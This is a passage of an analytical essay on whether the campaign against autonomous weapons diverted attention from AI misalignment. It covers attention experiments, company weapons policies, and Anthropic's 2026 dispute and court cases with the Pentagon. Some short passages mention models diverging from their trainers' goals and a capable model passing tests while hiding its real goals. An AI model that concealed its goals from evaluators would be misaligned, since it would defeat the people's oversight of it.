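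It is harder to show that the campaign worsened understanding of misalignment. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that an intelligent machine need not want to annihilate anyone, which is true but irrelevant, because misalignment doesn't require malice. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes an exasperated safety researcher who wished Pinker would read something on the subject "that isn't a news story". Tegmark had already listed the evil machine among the top myths about AI. Hollywood had been spreading that myth long before 2015, so there would have been poor news coverage of misalignment even without the weapons campaign.

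Turchin gives the clearest account of the complaint that the campaign was a distraction. He wrote in 2018 that some people thought the film distracted from what they saw as the real risk, AI that improves itself without limit. He cites Bogosian's 2017 post as an example of this view within the AI safety community, but Bogosian wrote it before the film came out and argued mainly that the weapons might do little harm. The post is therefore weak evidence of the complaint, although the complaint certainly existed.

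### Experiments on worry

Psychologists sometimes talk about a "finite pool of worry", meaning that people who become more anxious about one danger become less anxious about others. If worry about AI works this way, a film about drones could lower concern about misalignment even among people who understood that the two risks are different.

The best experiment on AI tests a related fear, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such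 as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

Participants then rated various risks. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risk differed from those of the control group. The adjusted p-value allows for the large number of hypotheses the studies tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

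| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
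| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one step. Only one of the seven results for immediate harm is negative. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect didn't reappear in the larger Study 3, whose published figures imply a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Reading about existential risk could still distract people slightly from immediate harms, but an effect as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely.

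*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes described the existential worry on social media as "sci-fi doom". She was plainly not trying to help people who worry about extinction, which makes her result a little more convincing. The post argues that worries about AI generally reinforce each other, and that claims of distraction should be presumed false.

The result is encouraging but indirect evidence for the weapons dispute. The experiment tested whether a distant danger distracts people from present ones, while the diversion claim is that a more immediate danger distracts them from a distant one. The effects could differ because participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they read, so their concern about immediate harms may be too strong to reduce easily. Concern about misalignment is weaker and might be easier to reduce.

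The scales also matter because participants could rate every risk nine out of ten, whereas a person with an hour for the news has to choose what to follow. Participants also answered after reading a handful of headlines rather than after years of coverage.

A better experiment would show people *Slaughterbots*, ask them about misalignment, and ask again a month later. It should also ask them to divide a fixed sum between autonomous weapons and misalignment, because the diversion claim is about such trade-offs.

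### Experiments on opinion about the weapons

If the film and the phrase "killer robots" frightened people into opposing the weapons, the campaign might have drawn interest that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The available experiments make this less likely. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, published one in 2018 and described it for the website Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers. They also asked which science fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample got this question before the ones about weapons and half got it after, to test whether a reminder of fictional robots had any effect.

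Neither the name nor the reminder of science fiction made a significant difference overall. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had just been reminded of it. Young and Carpenter call the effect among these fans strong. But being a fan was not randomly assigned, so part of the difference may come from whatever made these people like science fiction.

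A sample of 1,000 can also miss small effects. If half the sample gets one version of a yes-or-no question and half gets another, the answers have to differ by about six percentage points for the difference to be significant. The name "killer robots" could therefore have swayed a few per cent of Americans, or millions of people, without the experiment detecting it.

In other survey work, Carpenter found that the name made no difference to support for a ban campaign either, but did seem to affect media coverage. In her view, campaigners were channelling a fear the public already had. Any diversion is therefore more likely to have occurred in press coverage than in public opinion, since a catchy name can win newspaper coverage without changing what readers think.

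Public opinion about the weapons does change with the arguments people hear. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, reported in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. Carpenter argued in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that all his scenarios favoured the weapons, and that he would have objected if she had described them slaughtering civilians. A newer project, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, raises the similar problem that most experiments have used American respondents and many have used "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. People's opposition is real, but it seems to depend partly on the example they have in mind, so a campaign would have to keep reminding them of examples that support its case.

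None of this shows that misalignment would have gained public support if it had received the attention that went to weapons. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that try to influence public debate about AI, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages work. Their examples don't include weapons. Still, if it is hard to get people to act on extinction risk, there was less public mobilisation for the weapons campaign to displace.

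### Newsrooms, officials and researchers

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Most of the dispute about the weapons campaign concerns these institutional effects. People may be able to worry about another risk without worrying less about others, but an official who uses the month's only AI meeting to discuss drones can't use it to discuss misalignment, however worried he is about both.

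*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by asking whether the supposed effects exist, whether the talk caused them, and whether they distract anyone. The same questions apply to the claim that the campaign against autonomous weapons distracted from catastrophic risk. Press interest in the weapons certainly existed in late 2017, and FLI's film caused a good deal of it. Distraction is harder to show, because it requires evidence that an editor dropped a story about misalignment for one about weapons, or that an official took a meeting about drones instead of one about AGI.

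By 2023, some critics thought existential risk from AI was getting too much attention. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the topic came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in the months before the Bletchley summit. *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about AI doomsday, and a week later the *Washington Post* ran a critical article about elite students who had become fixated on it. If *Slaughterbots* drew attention away from misalignment in 2017, it did not keep existential risk from becoming a prominent topic.

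Official interest in autonomous weapons didn't fall as interest in extinction rose. The Bletchley summit and the first vote on autonomous weapons in the UN's First Committee both took place in November 2023. But ChatGPT had made every AI subject more newsworthy by then, so interest in both could rise even if each was taking some attention from the other. The weeks around the film's release on 12 November 2017 would make a better test. If stories about misalignment became rarer after that date while stories about drones multiplied, the diversion claim would have some direct support. Even then, coverage of superintelligence was probably due to fall anyway after Tegmark's book tour that autumn.

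## Weapons limits at AI companies and the 2026 dispute with the Pentagon

A company that turns down military work loses money, so its conduct is better evidence of what it takes seriously than a signature or a headline. If concern about autonomous weapons had become part of AI safety, we would expect the companies most worried about misalignment to limit the use of their models in such weapons, and to keep those limits when a government objects. Anthropic did this in 2026, but it is much less clear that the campaign influenced its decision.

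### The 2018 pledge and the KAIST boycott

FLI launched its pledge against autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Stockholm in July 2018. More than 2,400 people had signed by then, as Meyer reported in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (2018). The total soon reached 244 organisations and 3,187 people. Google DeepMind signed, and its co-founders also signed individually.

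In the pledge that DeepMind signed, the Future of Life Institute gave a moral and a practical reason against letting machines decide to kill. The moral reason was that the blame may fall on the wrong people or on nobody. The practical reason was that the weapons would destabilise every country and could become tools of oppression, especially when combined with surveillance. The pledge rules out such decisions altogether, so better technology would not release signatories from it. But it has no penalties, and DeepMind gave up little by signing because it wasn't selling weapons.

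The boycott of KAIST that spring, organised by Toby Walsh, had more force because the researchers threatened to stop working with the university. KAIST promised to do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control", which is the campaign's own phrase. This is the clearest case of the campaign changing an institution's stated policy, but KAIST denied that it had been working on such weapons, so it may not have had to give anything up.

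### Company policies from 2018 to 2025

Google's policy on weapons began with its employees, more than 3,000 of whom signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, in Business Law Today, quotes their statement that "Google should not be in the business of war" and their request for a policy against ever building warfare technology. Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, along with surveillance that violated international norms.

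FLI launched its pledge six weeks after Google's policy came out, so the pledge can't have caused the policy. The 2015 letter might have helped, since many people at Google knew of it. But the Google employees objected to military work in general, while FLI's campaign accepted most of it.

The companies later loosened these policies. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses and kept a narrower one on using its models to harm people or develop weapons. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms company, to defend against drones. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to work on weapons. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter, co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. That summer the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

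The companies' retreat from their weapons rules is discouraging for anyone who hoped the campaign had set a lasting standard, but most of the rules they gave up were broader than anything FLI had asked for. FLI doesn't object to missile defence, and drone defence is similar. The limit closest to its campaign, on weapons that choose and attack human targets by themselves, was still in Anthropic's contracts at the start of 2026.

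### The demand and the refusal

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the best record of what happened next. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Their terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while these limits were in force. The limits were only written terms, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use.

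In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude.

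Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. His department made the label official in early March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still emailing Amodei draft contract language and wrote that "we are very close here."

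The Pentagon has said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore about who decides how the military can use Claude. AFPI, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argued that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. Michael said the Pentagon was worried because Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception, and because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection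 to that use.

An army has good reason to avoid a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. That justifies choosing another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help with, but it doesn't justify telling other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

### OpenAI's agreement and the employees' letters

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the company's three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also opposed the label on Anthropic and had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

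OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows "all lawful purposes" but bars the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". How much this forbids depends on Pentagon policy, which Paul Scharre has described as requiring stricter review of such weapons, not prohibiting them. If he is right, the clause alone forbids little. OpenAI says the contract fixes today's rules even if the government later changes them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that American contract law doesn't support this claim.

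OpenAI relies more on technical limits. It runs its models only in the cloud, keeps control of its own safety software, and has security-cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only access is an obstacle for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre could still choose the drone's targets before takeoff.

Employees at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on an open letter on 27 February, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, the signatories wanted their companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without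 human oversight". The Decoder reported that over 100 Google AI employees also wrote to their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

In April more than 560 Google employees went further and asked their chief executive to refuse all classified work. They argued that they would never find out about harmful uses on a closed network. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* says Google was then reportedly close to a classified deal without the protections Anthropic had wanted.

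### The courts, and the position in December 2026

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Early ruling for Anthropic |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refusal to suspend the second label during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Final ruling for Anthropic on most claims, including the first label |
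| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Ruling for the Pentagon on the second label, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment. The law behind the first label concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Lin pointed out that the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which made little sense if officials thought the company was a saboteur. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.

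The Washington court applied a broader law from 2018. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It accepted that the company's intentions were noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

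On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant it.

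The Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic by 10 September, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described early use of frontier models that companies had adapted for the military. In October the BBC found that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, a story carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had been using Claude to help analyse intelligence in Maven, the programme that Google's employees had protested against in 2018. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, adds that the Pentagon had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, but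 it may have done little to prevent the use of other AI in them.

### Which of the reasons concern misalignment

Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits in his public refusal, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough". He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable. A company that had signed the 2018 pledge could hardly have made that offer, since signatories promise not to support the development of these weapons.

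Unreliability overlaps with misalignment but isn't the same thing. A drone that attacks an ambulance because it mistook it for an armoured vehicle is incompetent. It would be misaligned if training had rewarded it for the number of targets it hit, and it had learned to treat doubtful vehicles as enemies. Amodei's statement doesn't separate these cases. The California court came closer. It listed among the undisputed facts that models like Claude can produce responses "that diverge from the goals of the people that trained them", and added that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. The government could accept that and still want the final say.

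| Argument against autonomous weapons | Who made it | Would more capable models answer it? | Is it also about misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems make dangerous mistakes | Amodei, Tegmark | Partly | Yes, if the mistake comes from a goal nobody intended |
| They lack the judgement of trained soldiers | Amodei | Perhaps | Partly |
| Nobody may be to blame for a killing | The 2018 pledge | No | No |
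| They could help a government oppress people | The 2018 pledge | No | No, because obedient weapons are more useful to a tyrant |
| They could spread and escalate wars | Tegmark | No | Only if the escalation comes from unintended behaviour |

A more capable model should make fewer incompetent mistakes, but it may be no better aligned. It could also be better at passing tests that don't reveal its real goals. Someone who worries about misalignment should therefore want more than a good test record before letting a model control weapons. Amodei also called for oversight and "proper guardrails", which fits this view, but under his argument the limit could be removed once the systems are reliable enough.

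The Pentagon had its own alignment worry, but about the company's values instead of the machine's, which are the usual concern. Michael wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models that nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic also had no way to change or switch off a model once the Pentagon was running it. But the Washington majority replied that the Pentagon will need new versions, which the company shapes through training.

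That reasoning could affect work on misalignment. Training a model to refuse some orders is a standard safety method, and a developer might now hesitate to use it in a model for the government. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label. The danger may be smaller than this suggests, because the Pentagon let OpenAI keep full control of its safety software. The Pentagon seems to tolerate technical safeguards from a company that accepts its wording on lawful use.

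### How FLI and safety researchers responded

FLI responded on 27 February, before OpenAI had published its contract. Tegmark (2026), in *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum*, praised Anthropic and OpenAI and called on other companies to follow them. He said basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy and asked lawmakers to turn the limits into law. He agreed that current AI is unpredictable, but wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons even if they could be made to work. He also argued that *all* AI systems, especially weapons, should be under meaningful human control. FLI was thus treating the weapons as part of the general problem of controlling AI, which the 2015 letter had not done.

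The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, also covered the dispute in its AI Safety Newsletter. The issue, *Also, a new open letter advocating for pro-human values and control*, discussed the dispute as part of a wider trend towards automated warfare and said that OpenAI's contract allows autonomous "kill chains", which OpenAI denies. Writtenly Hub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, a weak source, reports that an OpenAI alignment researcher publicly criticised the company's deal.

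None of these responses treated the dispute as a distraction from misalignment, but they are a poor sample because people who saw it that way had less reason to write about it or sign a letter. The dispute did take up some of Anthropic's time. Amodei and Michael negotiated by email for three months, and the lawsuits have lasted much longer. Nobody knows what the company's leaders would have done about misalignment with that time.

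The dispute provides better evidence for the credibility claim than the campaign's earlier history does. In his post on 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". Because of a limit on weapons and surveillance, a senior official had publicly linked a movement that worries about catastrophic AI risk with an attempt to control the army. This was a little unfair to effective altruists, some of whom had argued against campaigning on weapons at all. Constantin reported that in September the Pentagon's chief technology officer dismissed a widely shared warning about AI from an Anthropic researcher. The dispute probably made him less receptive, but he might have dismissed the warning anyway.

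Hegseth didn't mention FLI or its campaign, however, and the loss of trust didn't extend across the whole government. In April Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, in talks that Anthropic called productive, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model. The two courts disagree about what caused the damage. If Lin is right that the government punished a safety-minded company for speaking out, other companies may keep quiet about AI risk. But if the Washington majority is right, companies can speak freely about catastrophic risk as long as they accept the contract.

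### Whether the campaign led to the limits

Jeff Dean is the best personal link between the campaign and the dispute. He signed the 2018 pledge while leading Google's AI research, and in 2026 he voiced support for Anthropic's position. But people sign pledges they already agree with, so this doesn't show that the campaign formed his opinion.

The wording is also a poor guide to where the companies' limits came from. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that automate "selecting and engaging targets", and the 2018 pledge has almost the same phrase. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already had similar wording in 2012, before FLI existed, and OpenAI's contract cites the current version of that directive. Neither OpenAI nor Amodei mentioned the 2015 letter or the pledge when explaining their limits.

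The limits have other plausible explanations. A company that sells a model for a task it can't do reliably risks being blamed for a disaster. Employees have been pushing for limits on military work since Maven, and AI companies compete hard for staff. Anthropic's founders started the company because they were worried about AI safety, and it told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. This explains the limit on surveillance as well as the one on weapons, whereas FLI's campaign was mainly about weapons.

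The campaign may have had more effect on what people asked for. In 2018 Google's employees wanted the company out of warfare altogether. In February 2026 employees at Google and OpenAI objected to two particular uses, one of which was killing without human oversight. The campaign had spent more than a decade teaching people to separate autonomous weapons from other military technology, so it may deserve some credit for the narrower objection. A simpler explanation is that the employees copied Anthropic's two limits, which were in the news that week.

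If the 2018 pledge had changed how companies behave, its signatories should have kept their limits on weapons work longer than other companies did. DeepMind signed it, and seven years later its parent company dropped its promise not to work on weapons. Anthropic, which didn't exist in 2018, kept its limit and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Two companies are too few to prove much, and DeepMind doesn't control Google's contracts. But crediting the campaign with Anthropic's refusal would require more direct evidence, such as a founder or policy drafter saying that the 2015 letter or the pledge was the reason for the limit.
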